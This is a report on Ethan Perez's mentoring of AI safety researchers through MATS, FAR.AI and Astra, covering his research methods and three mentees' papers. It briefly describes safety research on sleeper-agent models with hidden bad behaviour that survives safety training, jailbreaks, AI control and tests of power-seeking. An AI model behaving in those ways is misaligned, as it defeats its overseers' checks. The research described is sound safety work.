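# Ethan Perez as a mentor: MATS scholars and the Anthropic Fellows Program

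## Who Ethan Perez is and how he came to supervise outside researchers

Ethan Perez is an AI safety researcher. He earned his doctorate at New York University and in 2022 joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. He leads one of its safety research teams. Since 2021 he has also supervised people from outside his employer. He started with interns, then supervised researchers at a non-profit he helped lead, and later took on participants in programmes that bring newcomers into the field, such as MATS, which pairs them with experienced mentors for about three months.

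Perez became interested in AI safety as a computer science undergraduate, through the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. 80,000 Hours writes in its profile *Ethan Perez* that he was especially interested in debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who wins. He took an internship at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and nearly left to start a robotics company with a friend, but a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser helped persuade him to get more research experience and a doctorate instead. The organisation has an obvious interest in publicising stories like this. At New York University, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela advised him, according to FAR.AI's page *Ethan Perez*, and he wrote his thesis on fixing undesirable behaviour in language models. He also spent time at DeepMind, Facebook AI Research,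 Uber and Google. At Anthropic he led the adversarial robustness team, which studies how well models resist people trying to make them misbehave. According to MATS's profile *Ethan Perez*, his team also works on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the model itself tries to get round them.

### What a newcomer to the field needs

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Some of it is theoretical or conceptual, but Perez does empirical work, running experiments on existing models. For example, a researcher who suspects that a model tells users what they want to hear might write a few hundred test questions, run several models on them, change something in the training or the instructions, and measure again. Sometimes a failure occurs too rarely to study, so researchers deliberately create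 a model that has it. They call this a model organism of misalignment, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Another recurring problem is scalable oversight, or how to supervise an AI system on tasks that its supervisors cannot check unaided.

Anyone with a laptop can start on this research, but getting to a publishable result is harder. When Anthropic launched its own programme for newcomers, it wrote that many talented researchers and engineers were interested in safety research but unsure how to move into it. A mentor helps with judgments that are hard to learn from papers, such as which question is worth several months and when to drop it. In a MATS survey of its summer 2023 cohort, 61% of participants credited their mentor with at least half of the programme's value. That figure is self-reported and covers fifteen mentors, including Perez. Other participants put more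 weight on their peers and the wider research community in Berkeley.

Researchers also need money for computing, since every experiment means paying to query a model or renting hardware to train one. The Astra Fellowship, another programme for newcomers, now pays its participants $8,400 a month and gives them up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Constellation, the Berkeley research centre that runs it.

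Full-time research for half a year is hard to combine with a job, which is a reason to pay a salary. Survey answers weaken that case a little: 35% of the MATS alumni who responded said they would have taken part for nothing, and the average respondent would have accepted $2,160 a month. But Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues note in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that the survey could not include people who never joined because the money was too little.

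### Internships, grants and a non-profit

Perez first sought outside researchers through a job advertisement, *Language Model Alignment Research Internships*, which he posted in December 2021, during the last year of his doctorate. It offered full-time remote work at $70 an hour, starting in early 2022. He expected each project to take four to eight months and to end in a first-author paper at a leading machine learning or language-processing conference. Applicants needed strong software engineering skills, such as the ability to find high-quality text quickly within petabytes of web data. Research experience was desirable.

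He also listed sample projects: training language models from the start on more factual and better-behaved text, letting models learn from richer human feedback than a numerical score, and finding cases of inverse scaling, where a model that is better at predicting text does worse at some task people care about. All three led to papers. FAR.AI's list of the work Perez did with it includes one on pretraining with human preferences, several on learning from written feedback, and the report of a public competition that drew 99 submissions and yielded 11 inverse-scaling tasks. The list does not show whether the interns he hired through that notice wrote these papers.

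Philanthropy funded Perez's early mentees. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had also helped fund his doctorate, recommended $425,800 for salaries and equipment so that he could hire and supervise four engineers to work on misalignment in language models. A second grant, of $463,693 over 18 months, supported further projects under his lead. Open Philanthropy describes it as following support from October 2021, which almost certainly dates the first grant to two months before the internship notice. It is reasonable to guess that the first grant paid for the internships, although Perez did not name a funder in the notice. The grant comes to about $106,000 per engineer, close to the roughly $97,000 that someone would earn in eight months at $70 an hour and forty hours a week.

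Both grants went to the Fund for Alignment Research, a non-profit now called FAR.AI. The third, of $645,750, paid the research expenses of independent researchers whom Perez would mentor. Open Philanthropy listed the recipient as "FAR AI", so the grant probably came after July 2022, when the organisation was still using its old name. The three grants total about $1.5 million.

In July 2022, Perez, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi presented the Fund for Alignment Research in a public hiring notice. Perez had just finished his doctorate, while Gleave and Emmons were still working on theirs at Berkeley and Shi on hers at Columbia. They had noticed that academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution to hire them through, while many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but lacked "a stepping stone into the field". The Fund would offer "a technical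 team as a service", recruiting, training and managing engineers and lending them to researchers. At first it lent them mostly to its own four leaders, free of charge, and was testing the same arrangement with two professors' laboratories.

Research engineers got renewable contracts of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour, working remotely or in Berkeley. They could work part-time, from 20 hours a week. This was closer to ordinary employment than the internships were, since the pay range included the internships' $70 an hour and the notice promised mentorship and connections but not a first-author paper. The Fund said it would favour the research agendas it considered most promising if demand exceeded what its staff could handle. FAR.AI now describes Perez as a past collaborator, and the latest paper it lists for him dates from October 2023.

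### MATS and the Astra Fellowship

By then he had moved on to MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme earlier called SERI MATS after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which helped to found it. MATS used to call its participants "scholars" and now calls them "fellows". This report uses "scholars" to distinguish them from members of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which Anthropic says has taken in more than 200 people since early 2025.

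Perez first mentored at SERI MATS in summer 2023. SERI MATS had not named him as a mentor for the previous winter, and MATS counts him as one of five new mentors among fifteen in its account of the summer. That cohort drew 461 applicants. Sixty-nine started a month of online training, and 60 went on to the eight-week research phase, which most of them spent in Berkeley. SERI MATS told applicants that scholars could expect an hour or two a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. The stipend was $40 an hour. Afterwards, 33 scholars applied for a four-month extension and 25 got it.

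MATS groups its scholars into streams, each made up of mentors and scholars who share an application and a research area. Perez was at first the only mentor in his stream, *Aligning Language Models*. Its application had twelve required short questions and seven optional ones, followed by a coding challenge of up to 90 minutes. Perez wanted only applicants who saw at least a 25% chance that they would continue with him full-time after MATS, for perhaps four to six months. Including the two months of MATS, a project would last six to eight months, which was within the range he had advertised in 2021. The programme therefore solved his recruiting and housing problem without changing his planned project length.

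One of that summer's scholars, Dan Valentine, later worked with him on a paper about debate. In a testimonial that MATS publishes, Valentine says Perez spent a lot of time discussing the research, got the team access to more models and a large computing budget, and introduced them to people who became collaborators. Programmes publish only favourable testimonials, but this one is at least specific, and most of what it mentions is hard for a newcomer to get alone.

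Perez also changed how MATS itself operates. Until autumn 2023, its staff offered scholars optional coaching on things like productivity and career plans, and usually did not talk to the mentors. During that autumn's extension, as Rocket and colleagues recount, Perez and MATS's London coordinator had a staff member hold compulsory weekly meetings with each of Perez's scholars. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing it needed and whether the scholar had any feedback for Perez, then condensed the answers into a weekly report for him. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins".

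MATS adopted the model for its next cohort under the name Research Management. Other mentors liked it, though less enthusiastically. The median mentor that winter estimated that it had saved four hours of productive time and was worth $3,000. On average, mentors rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.7 out of 10. MATS also took up Perez's suggestion to screen applicants with a standard programming test from CodeSignal, though its budget covered only 20 to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Forty per cent of the scholars MATS accepted had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants.

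It is unclear whether Perez mentored in MATS that same winter. MATS named him in its call for applications. Constellation was launching the Astra Fellowship at the time, with housing, travel and a monthly stipend, and a comment under its announcement lists Perez, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans as mentors in both programmes. But when Rocket and colleagues listed that winter's MATS mentors the following May, they included only Hubinger of those four. Most likely, the other three took people on through Astra instead. The choice of programme made little financial difference to a newcomer, because MATS had cut its stipend to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, and Constellation had matched it. MATS estimated that the cut let it take about 18 more scholars.

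MATS has since grown to about 90 scholars and 40 mentors in summer 2024, according to MATS, and 98 scholars and 57 mentors in summer 2025. The ratio fell from four scholars per mentor in Perez's first summer to fewer than two in 2025, which makes sense for an organisation that has long called mentor time its limiting constraint.

The main programme now lasts 10 to 12 weeks, full-time, in Berkeley or London. Applicants first choose broad tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and those who get through apply to particular streams. MATS promises at least an hour a week with a mentor, and research managers also meet most scholars weekly. Scholars normally hand in a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, up from four months in 2023. In recent cohorts, about 80% of those who applied for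 an extension got one.

### The Anthropic stream

Perez used to recruit for MATS under his own name alone. MATS's *Anthropic* now lists him as one of eleven mentors in a joint stream, and candidates apply to all of them with a single application. The others include Sam Bowman, who runs a research group on alignment and model welfare, and Nicholas Carlini, who specialises in attacks on machine learning systems. The stream's topics range from model organisms and scalable oversight to security and model welfare. The mentors ask for "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly".

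Scholars enter the programme without a mentor. At the start, Anthropic holds a session where mentors pitch projects, and scholars may pitch their own. Scholars then have about a week to try projects out and look for problems that would make a project fail, before anyone commits to it, and then they submit their preferences. Assignments begin in the second week. The mentor who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor, and other interested mentors can join as co-mentors.

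In the old stream, applicants chose Perez and he matched them to one of his ideas. Now the mentor depends on the project, so someone who applies hoping to work with him may be mentored by Bowman or Carlini instead. The stream's successes therefore don't necessarily reflect his mentoring.

The number of scholars Perez has mentored is not on record. MATS publishes totals for its cohorts but not for each mentor. Counting scholars from his papers would be unreliable, because he is an author on some whose lead researchers may have had a different main supervisor.

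## How he supervises a project and chooses its question

Perez described how he works with mentees in two texts from 2024. In February he posted *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a long guide that includes his default rules for projects outside Anthropic, and he later expanded it. An interview, *How I select alignment research projects*, followed in April. His interviewers were Henry Sleight, then one of his mentees in the Astra Fellowship, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Both texts are better evidence of what Perez asks for than of the supervision each mentee received.

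### What he looks for in a collaborator

The guide gives rough weights to the qualities he sees in his strongest collaborators.

| Weight | Quality | What doing very well looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | Speed of implementation | Discusses an idea one day and reports the next day whether it worked |
| 25% | Getting things to work | Finds out why a method fails and fixes it, even where others could not |
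| 10% | Day-to-day direction | Proposes better next steps than Perez would |
| 10% | Overall direction | Spots important questions and tests new ideas without asking first |
| 5% | Clear communication | Sends plots and messages that need few follow-up questions |
| 5% | Other | Helps teammates, takes feedback well, tells Perez what he could do better |

The first two rows add up to the 70% he gives to what he calls getting ideas to work quickly. He intends these weights for experimental work on language models, not for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He also changes them by role, and execution counts for even more for first-time researchers because they usually work on a question Perez has already scoped. Direction gets 20% partly because he supplies it himself, and the figure doesn't mean he thinks direction matters little to the research.

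He mostly uses "speed" to mean designing the smallest experiment that could answer the question. He wants mentees to tolerate messy code until it slows them down, and to ask for help as soon as they notice they are going slowly.

Perez says he only began to meet some of these criteria after five years of research, and still misses others. But he thinks most people could reach a good level with 6 to 18 months of practice, and recalls being bad at fast implementation half a year into his own research. He may be too optimistic about "most people", since the mentees he has watched improve had usually passed a demanding application process first.

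### The cheapest experiment first

Perez takes his main principle from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who advises reducing uncertainty as fast as possible. A researcher can sometimes message a language model from a phone to answer a question that would otherwise need a large training run. Perez thinks that ordering experiments carefully can yield ten or more times as much information in the same time.

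He tries ideas in a fixed order and wants a very good reason for skipping a step. For example, a researcher who wants a model to write test questions that reveal flattery starts in an ordinary chat window. She sends 10 to 100 messages to several models and rewrites her instructions whenever she sees a mistake. This needs no code, and each answer takes seconds. If instructions alone don't work, she writes one to ten ideal examples and adds them to the prompt. Then she looks for an existing set of labelled examples and includes as many as the model can read at once. Finding the data takes a while, but she still doesn't need to train a model.

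The next step is best-of-N sampling. The model answers the same prompt N times, a second model scores the answers, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring one. Perez considers 8 samples acceptable and 100 great. Each additional sample takes more compute, but the method needs little tuning and often does as well as reinforcement learning.

She fine-tunes only after that. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the output she wants, and it requires her to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A bad choice can make a good idea look like a failure. Perez suggests a check using the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the right answers. If there are two possible answers and a model gives each a 50% chance, its loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. A fine-tuned model that can't get below this on new examples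 is doing no better than guessing.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive, comes last because it takes longer, uses more computing power and needs more complicated code. A mistake in the scoring can also waste the whole run. Best-of-N sampling helps here too, because it shows what the highest-scoring answers look like before anyone trains on them.

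The order works well for finding out what a model can do, but less well for questions about training itself, such as whether safety training removes a hidden behaviour, because answering those requires training a model.

Perez wants experiments that people run often to finish within about 16 hours. A researcher with an eight-hour working day can then start one in the evening, read the results in the morning, and spend the day preparing the next. A longer run delays the next experiment. To save time, he suggests using a smaller model, shortening the prompts, or testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset. He wouldn't go below 300, which was about the minimum for clean trends in the inverse-scaling competition.

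In the interview, Perez called it a red flag if each round of experiments takes more than a day or the first needs a month of preparation. He allowed for exceptions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, probably took OpenAI's alignment team many months to set up, and he thought it may have been worth it.

### Daily messages and weekly slides

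Each project has its own Slack channel. After every full day of work, mentees post what they did, what they will do next and what is holding them up. Perez skims these posts but may take up to a week to answer a message. He mainly wants to notice when someone is working on the wrong thing before the weekly meeting. He asks for the full background each time, because he supervises many projects and forgets the details. If one or two facts about an experiment are missing, he may be unable to interpret the result, and he might not look again for another 12 hours.

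Mentees bring slides with plots and tables to the weekly meeting, and a list of next steps in order of priority. Perez reasons that the others in the meeting know less about the project and find it easier to rank a list than to come up with one. Writing the list also gives newcomers practice at choosing experiments. Mentees decide what to discuss, and Perez usually arrives without questions of his own.

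They can also book a call with him whenever they like. He wants a one-to-one conversation every four weeks, even if there is nothing particular to discuss. He also suggests that full-time researchers meet their other collaborators without him at least once a week. People who have already led two or more papers can work more independently.

According to *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, almost everyone books too few meetings. An Astra participant who had worked with Perez for some months agreed in a comment, adding that his mentees underestimate how useful it is to tell him too much. But they may have a good reason to hold back, because mentors help decide who gets a funded extension. MATS has noticed that scholars sometimes hide problems from the people who evaluate them. This is probably the weakest part of the arrangement, which depends on mentees to report their own difficulties.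 In autumn 2023, Perez and MATS tried compulsory weekly check-ins, which gave scholars someone else to tell, although that person's report also went to Perez.

In MATS's survey for winter 2023–24, when the programme had 63 scholars, they rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of MATS. The average the previous summer was 8.0. These figures cover all mentors, and Perez is not on MATS's list of mentors for that winter, so they don't measure how well his methods work.

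In a later survey of alumni, 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, but 82% said the same of their peers. MATS found that the less helpful mentors were generally inexperienced or very short of time. Perez had plenty of experience by 2024 but many projects to supervise, and his system of written updates and prepared meetings looks like a sensible way to get more done in a few hours.

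### One project at a time

Perez advises junior researchers against splitting their time between projects. Every project takes a fixed amount of time each week for meetings, reading and keeping track of what everyone else is doing, and newcomers need more time for this because they know less about the field. As an illustration, he said in the interview that a first-time researcher working 20 hours a week contributes almost nothing, while one working 30 hours contributes about ten useful hours. On those numbers, someone who splits a 40-hour week equally between two projects would contribute almost nothing to either, but could contribute about 20 useful hours by working on only one.

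He thinks the gains then grow faster than the hours. At 60 hours or more, a researcher has the whole codebase in mind and can build on experiments from earlier in the week. He uses these numbers as an illustration and didn't measure them. They seem to conflict with the Fund for Alignment Research's offer of part-time contracts from 20 hours a week, although an experienced engineer would spend fewer hours on fixed overhead than a beginner.

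Sixty hours is also a lot to ask of anyone. In the guide, Perez warns that many researchers burn out. He says people should increase their hours over months or years, and only while it feels comfortable. He cares more about productive hours than total hours. Still, a newcomer who hopes for a funded extension may remember the 60 hours better than the warning.

Perez thinks researchers often get stuck on projects that are progressing, but too slowly. He suggests they keep talking to people about other ideas while they work on their main project, and perhaps write a two-page proposal for one of those ideas. If it looks promising, they can pause the main project for a week to test it. He finds it easier to drop a project when he is excited about another one.

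### Starting from a result or from a problem

Perez chooses projects in two ways. Working top-down, he starts with a problem and looks for an approach that would help solve it. Working bottom-up, he pursues a technique or quick result that looks promising and works out along the way what problem it might help with. He couldn't say which he does more often, because many projects mix the two.

His tests of situational awareness, meaning whether a model can tell that it is being trained or tested, were almost purely bottom-up. He knew other researchers cared about the subject but had read only a little about why. One day he thought of a question, tried it on some models and got an interesting answer, so he carried on.

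Perez's work on model-written evaluations started from a problem, but a quick experiment gave him the method and showed him that the work deserved his full attention. He wanted to test whether models would say that they sought power or had other undesirable traits. He wrote some questions himself and paid Surge, a data-labelling company, to produce more, but each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the tests instead. By the end of the weekend he had a bunch of working tests, and the method went on to produce hundreds. He had been spending about a fifth of his time on this work, and now dropped his main project for it.

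For the sleeper agents project, the researchers gave models hidden bad behaviour and tested whether standard safety training would remove it. In some cases it didn't. Evan Hubinger, Perez's colleague at Anthropic, first spent a week considering which model organisms would be worth building, and this helped the team choose the project. A quick experiment wouldn't have helped much, because they were unsure what was worth demonstrating and couldn't learn that from a model's answers.

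Perez thinks bottom-up work is most productive just after a new generation of models or a new capability appears, when there are many easy discoveries. Top-down work makes more sense when a particular problem has a deadline. In 2024 he focused on jailbreaks, which get models to ignore their safety training, because he expected them to cause serious harm fairly soon.

He has changed his mind about how much to read before starting a project. Early in his career he would spend a month reading earlier papers. Later he decided that most of them had little to do with alignment and largely stopped. By 2024 he thought the right amount depended on the topic, and recommended a quick look, perhaps a day, for relevant work. He worries about newcomers who spend one to three months reading criticisms of every research direction and lose their motivation, when they could have fine-tuned a model in an hour.

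As a check on this experimenting, Perez writes up a day's results or a two-page plan and sends it to people whose judgment he respects, including researchers at the safety organisation Redwood Research. He says the most useful objection at that stage is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded. He also says that a purely bottom-up approach is likely to work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or checks the one they have. Readers of the interview who copy his method on their own may lack the mentor that his mentees have.

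### Whether ideas or execution are scarce

A commenter under the interview thought that nobody should copy how Perez chooses projects, which the commenter described as starting from whatever seemed quick and easy while paying attention to what other people were talking about. The commenter expected this to reliably produce papers that people would discuss, but said the work would have "basically-zero counterfactual impact" because someone else would probably have done something similar anyway. It would add a little to what the field was already doing, without changing how people think about AI or build it. The commenter said this was a criticism of his project choice, not of him as a researcher in general.

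Perez replied that people who don't like his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. He accepted that the approach was controversial on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, but said it was less so among machine learning researchers. He thought that some fairly promising research agendas had too few people working on them, and that fast, competent work could, for example, double the amount of good research on one. He said that anyone who thinks the existing agendas are unpromising, or already get more work than they deserve, should choose differently. He also likes top-down work, and gave sleeper agents as an example.

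They disagree, then, about whether the field lacks good ideas or people to test them. Another quick paper on a familiar topic does little if good ideas are scarce, but it could be valuable if there are plenty of them and few people are testing them.

Perez has a decent case for the second view, at least as of 2024. He said that people often discuss an alignment topic for a long time without turning it into an experiment, and according to the guide, others almost never publish a junior researcher's exact project first. If he is right, the commenter's "someone else" might have taken years to appear. But an experiment that takes Perez a weekend is also quick for everyone else, so the argument gets weaker as more people enter the field. An unsigned analysis of selection data by MATS (2026) counts about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, compared with 461 for Perez's first summer.

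### When agents write the code

AI agents now write most research code, so a reader asked Perez under the guide whether speed of implementation still deserves 45%. The reader argued that anyone with an agent can now quickly turn an idea into a series of experiments, and that the hard part is keeping the project on course and understanding what the results mean.

Perez's employer, Anthropic, made a similar point in a notice for its Residency, a paid research placement for established technical people with a November 2026 application deadline. It wrote that as models improve, success in AI research depends more and more on setting a good agenda and deciding which work is worthwhile. Perez is one of the Residency's potential mentors. The notice is an advertisement aimed at senior people, who probably like to be told that judgment matters more than coding, but few organisations are better placed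 than Anthropic to see what agents have changed.

MATS adopted the CodeSignal programming test at Perez's suggestion. According to the MATS analysis, scores on the test helped predict who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of scholars' work, a pattern that held across three cohorts. Programming skill may still have mattered, since the mentors rated only people who had been admitted, many of them presumably with high scores, and a general programming test measures only part of what Perez means by speed. But the result is a reason to doubt that picking the best programmers gets you the best researchers.

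The 45% should probably be lower, though not zero. It covers both writing code and working out the smallest experiment that would answer a question. Writing code is much less of an advantage now that everyone has agents, but choosing the experiment still takes judgment, as does noticing that an impressive number comes from a mistake. The Anthropic stream at MATS still asks for people who can run many experiments quickly, so its mentors evidently still care about speed.

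The change could be awkward for newcomers. Perez said in 2024 that he often chose the direction and the mentee did most of the experimental work. If an agent can do much of that work, a junior researcher has to be useful in other ways sooner, and may get less of the practice that Perez says teaches people to pick good experiments.

His advice on the order of experiments has held up better. An agent can write the code for a training run in minutes, but the run may still take all night, so it makes sense to try the chat window first and to keep runs under 16 hours. The weekly meeting may now be harder to manage. Perez wanted mentees to produce more results than they could discuss in an hour, which is no longer difficult with several agents working at once. Mentees now have to spend more time deciding which results are sound and important enough to put on the slides.

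## Three papers by researchers he supervised

Three well-known papers by Perez's mentees appeared in 2023 and early 2024, before AI agents could do much of a researcher's work. All three are about getting language models to do what people want. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a scoring model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Comparisons are quick to make, but they don't include the rater's reasons, and they are little use if the rater can't tell which answer is right.

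### Learning from written comments

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) ask people to write comments instead. A language model first summarises a Reddit post, and a person comments on the summary's most serious shortcoming. The model then drafts five revisions based on the post, its summary and the comment. To choose one, the researchers ask a model whether each revision incorporates the comment. They word the question in five ways and keep the revision with the highest average probability of a yes. Finally, they fine-tune a model on the posts and the chosen revisions, without the comments, so that it learns to write the better summary on the first attempt.

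*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an earlier version of the method. A woman had written on Reddit that she suspected her boyfriend of lying about visiting an old flame. The model's first summary was a single question about whether to ask her "committed" boyfriend if he had lied. A researcher commented that "committed" should be removed, because the post didn't emphasise that, and listed three missing facts: the visit would have been early in the relationship, he had already denied it when they were both drunk, and he had lied to her before. The chosen revision dropped the word and added all three facts. When the model revised the summary without the comment, it kept "committed" and added only that she was torn.

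For the 2023 paper, the researchers hired annotators to comment on 5,000 summaries and write ideal summaries of the same posts. Human judges then compared the models' summaries of 698 new posts with summaries written by people.

| Model | How often judges preferred its summary to a person's |
|---|---|
| Instruction-following GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the first drafts | 27.3% |
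| GPT-3 trained on people's summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the revisions, best of 64 attempts | 50.8% |

Training on the revisions worked slightly better than training on people's summaries, even though the people's summaries were better. The researchers think the revisions were easier for the model to imitate. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, and each figure has a standard error of 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But training on revisions also worked better in the smaller experiments, with 100 and 1,000 examples.

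The result in the last row depends heavily on ordinary comparisons. The researchers trained a scoring model on people's preferences between pairs of summaries, then used it to pick the best of 64 attempts. Using the scoring model this way with the instruction-following model, without any training on comments, beat every method that used fine-tuning alone. Training on comments still helped, since combining it with the scoring model did best.

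The comments may not have added enough to justify the effort. Judges preferred the revisions to the first drafts 69.1% of the time, but they also preferred the new version 59.4% of the time when the model tried again without a comment. Annotators took about three minutes to write a comment, one minute to make a comparison, and slightly over three minutes to write a new summary. The researchers gave each method the same number of examples rather than the same amount of annotators' time, which favours comments.

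The 2022 version reported that a model trained using only 100 comments wrote summaries about as good as people's. In the larger study, a model trained on 100 revisions beat people's summaries 19.6% of the time, which was worse than the instruction-following model did with no further training. The earlier test was easier because the researchers wrote the comments and judged the results themselves, and because their human summaries came from Reddit users. Judges preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' 72% of the time. Perez likes to start with quick experiments, and this one shows why a promising result needs a larger follow-up.

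This work came from New York University and FAR.AI, where Scheurer worked with Perez on aligning language models, according to FAR.AI's page *Jérémy Scheurer*. Scheurer and his co-author Jun Shern Chan thank Open Philanthropy for funding, which fits the grant Perez received to hire four engineers. Learning from richer feedback was also a sample project in his internship notice, so they were probably among his first hires. Perez is the last author, the usual place for a supervisor, and one of the paper's two contacts. His exact contribution is less clear than for the other two papers.

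The human comments were the first part of the method that researchers could do without. Before the 2023 paper came out, researchers at Anthropic had already trained a chatbot on revisions prompted by a model's own criticism, as part of a method called Constitutional AI. In *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, a post about the 2023 paper, the team accepted that their method couldn't simply replace reinforcement learning from human feedback. Once people have trained a scoring model, it can judge any number of new answers, but the team's method needed a new comment for every answer it revised.

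They were optimistic that models would eventually write good comments, but thought this needed more research. In a companion study on programming, an early GPT-3 model had responded to faulty code with remarks such as "Great job!" A 2024 journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, covers both the summary and programming experiments. Current models write much better critiques than GPT-3 did, so there is little reason to pay people for comments on short summaries. People's comments would still matter where a model hasn't learned what they want.

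### Applying preferences during pretraining

Companies usually pretrain a model to predict enormous amounts of internet text, including insults, and then try to train the bad behavior out of it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it would be better to apply human preferences from the start. They pointed out that large models resist forgetting what they have learned. Deleting all the bad text beforehand would also prevent the model from learning anything else from it.

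Their most successful method was conditional training. A program scores every sentence in the training text, or every line if the text is code. It puts a "good" tag before those that score above a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. The model then learns to predict the text as usual, tags included. Suppose a forum post explains how to repair a bicycle and then insults the person who asked. The model can still learn about bicycles from the post, but it also learns that insults tend to follow the bad tag. After training, users start every request with the good tag, and the model produces the kind of text that followed that tag in the training data.

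Ordinary pretraining maximises log p(x₁, …, xₙ), the log probability the model assigns to a document's sentences. Conditional training maximises log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ), where each tag c labels the sentence after it. The tags are the only change, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

Korbak and colleagues tried to reduce three things in model output: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke a standard style guide. They compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the scores, including filtering, which removes the worst documents. With ordinary pretraining, the average toxicity of the model's output was 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1. Conditional training reduced it by 92%, to 0.0011.

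The model lost little ability on English text. It predicted the last word of a passage about as well as an ordinary model, and also did about as well after fine-tuning on a set of language tests. It lost some ability at programming, where filtering worked better, and its output was slightly less varied.

Starting early also helped. On personal information, conditional training throughout gave a score of 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when the researchers began using feedback halfway through and 0.0023 when they used it only for the last tenth of training. Even a tenth is far more than developers normally spend on fine-tuning. The researchers then had another model write prompts to provoke bad output, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The conditionally trained model leaked as much personal information after ten rounds as a fine-tuned one did after the first.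 But the leaks were still increasing at the end, so a persistent attacker could probably extract more.

The models had only 124 million parameters, about 1,400 times fewer than the largest GPT-3. No one rated the training text, despite the "human preferences" in the title. A toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a style checker scored it, and the same programs then measured the results. The results show that the models learned to satisfy these programs, but they are weaker evidence that people would like the output better. Scoring each sentence separately is also poorly suited to problems like flattery, because the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and dishonest in another.

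Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning but left it out of their comparison with fine-tuning, because they couldn't get it to match simpler fine-tuning. So their results also don't show that conditional training beats reinforcement learning done well.

In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (University of Sussex), Korbak (2024) credits Perez with the initial, high-level idea for this paper. Korbak turned it into a concrete experiment, wrote the paper and most of the code, and ran most of the experiments. Perez describes a similar division of labour for newcomers. For another paper in the thesis, Korbak had the idea and Perez helped with the framing.

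Korbak had two supervisors at Sussex and was also affiliated with New York University and FAR.AI, so Perez was an additional mentor. Yet Korbak calls him "the single most influential person in my research journey" and recalls countless hours discussing experiments and learning to write about them convincingly. People tend to be generous in acknowledgements, but the list of each person's contributions supports Korbak's.

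Google soon provided some support for the idea at a much larger scale. It added similar tags to only a fraction of the pretraining text for PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, and Korbak and colleagues report that this worked well against toxicity. If tagging a fraction is enough, developers can get some of the benefit without scoring all the text, but there is also less reason to apply preferences throughout pretraining. As far as companies disclose their methods, they still do most alignment training after pretraining, so the paper's main recommendation has not become standard practice.

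### Debate before a judge who hasn't read the text

Written comments and tags both require someone or some program to recognise a bad answer. Debate is meant for cases where the judge can't do that alone. Perez had already co-written a paper on debate in 2019, in which the debaters could only pick out passages from a text. Early results with people were discouraging. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 study in which people who heard AI-generated arguments for different answers did no better on a difficult multiple-choice test than people who didn't.

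Khan, Hughes and colleagues got a much better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

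The researchers compared this with what they call consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also tested judges who had no help.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored about 92% when it could read the story itself, so debate closed well over half the gap. Human judges did about as well as people who had read the text, who scored 89% on the hard questions in an earlier study. The judges also had a good sense of when they were right. They were at least 75% sure of their answers on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right. Letting them question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

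To make debaters more persuasive, the researchers mostly used best-of-N sampling. They generated up to 32 versions of each argument, and a model that had access to neither the story nor the correct answer chose the most convincing one. They then held a tournament between 20 debaters and rated them as in chess. All the debaters did better when arguing for the right answer, and the advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. Judges were therefore more accurate when both debaters were good.

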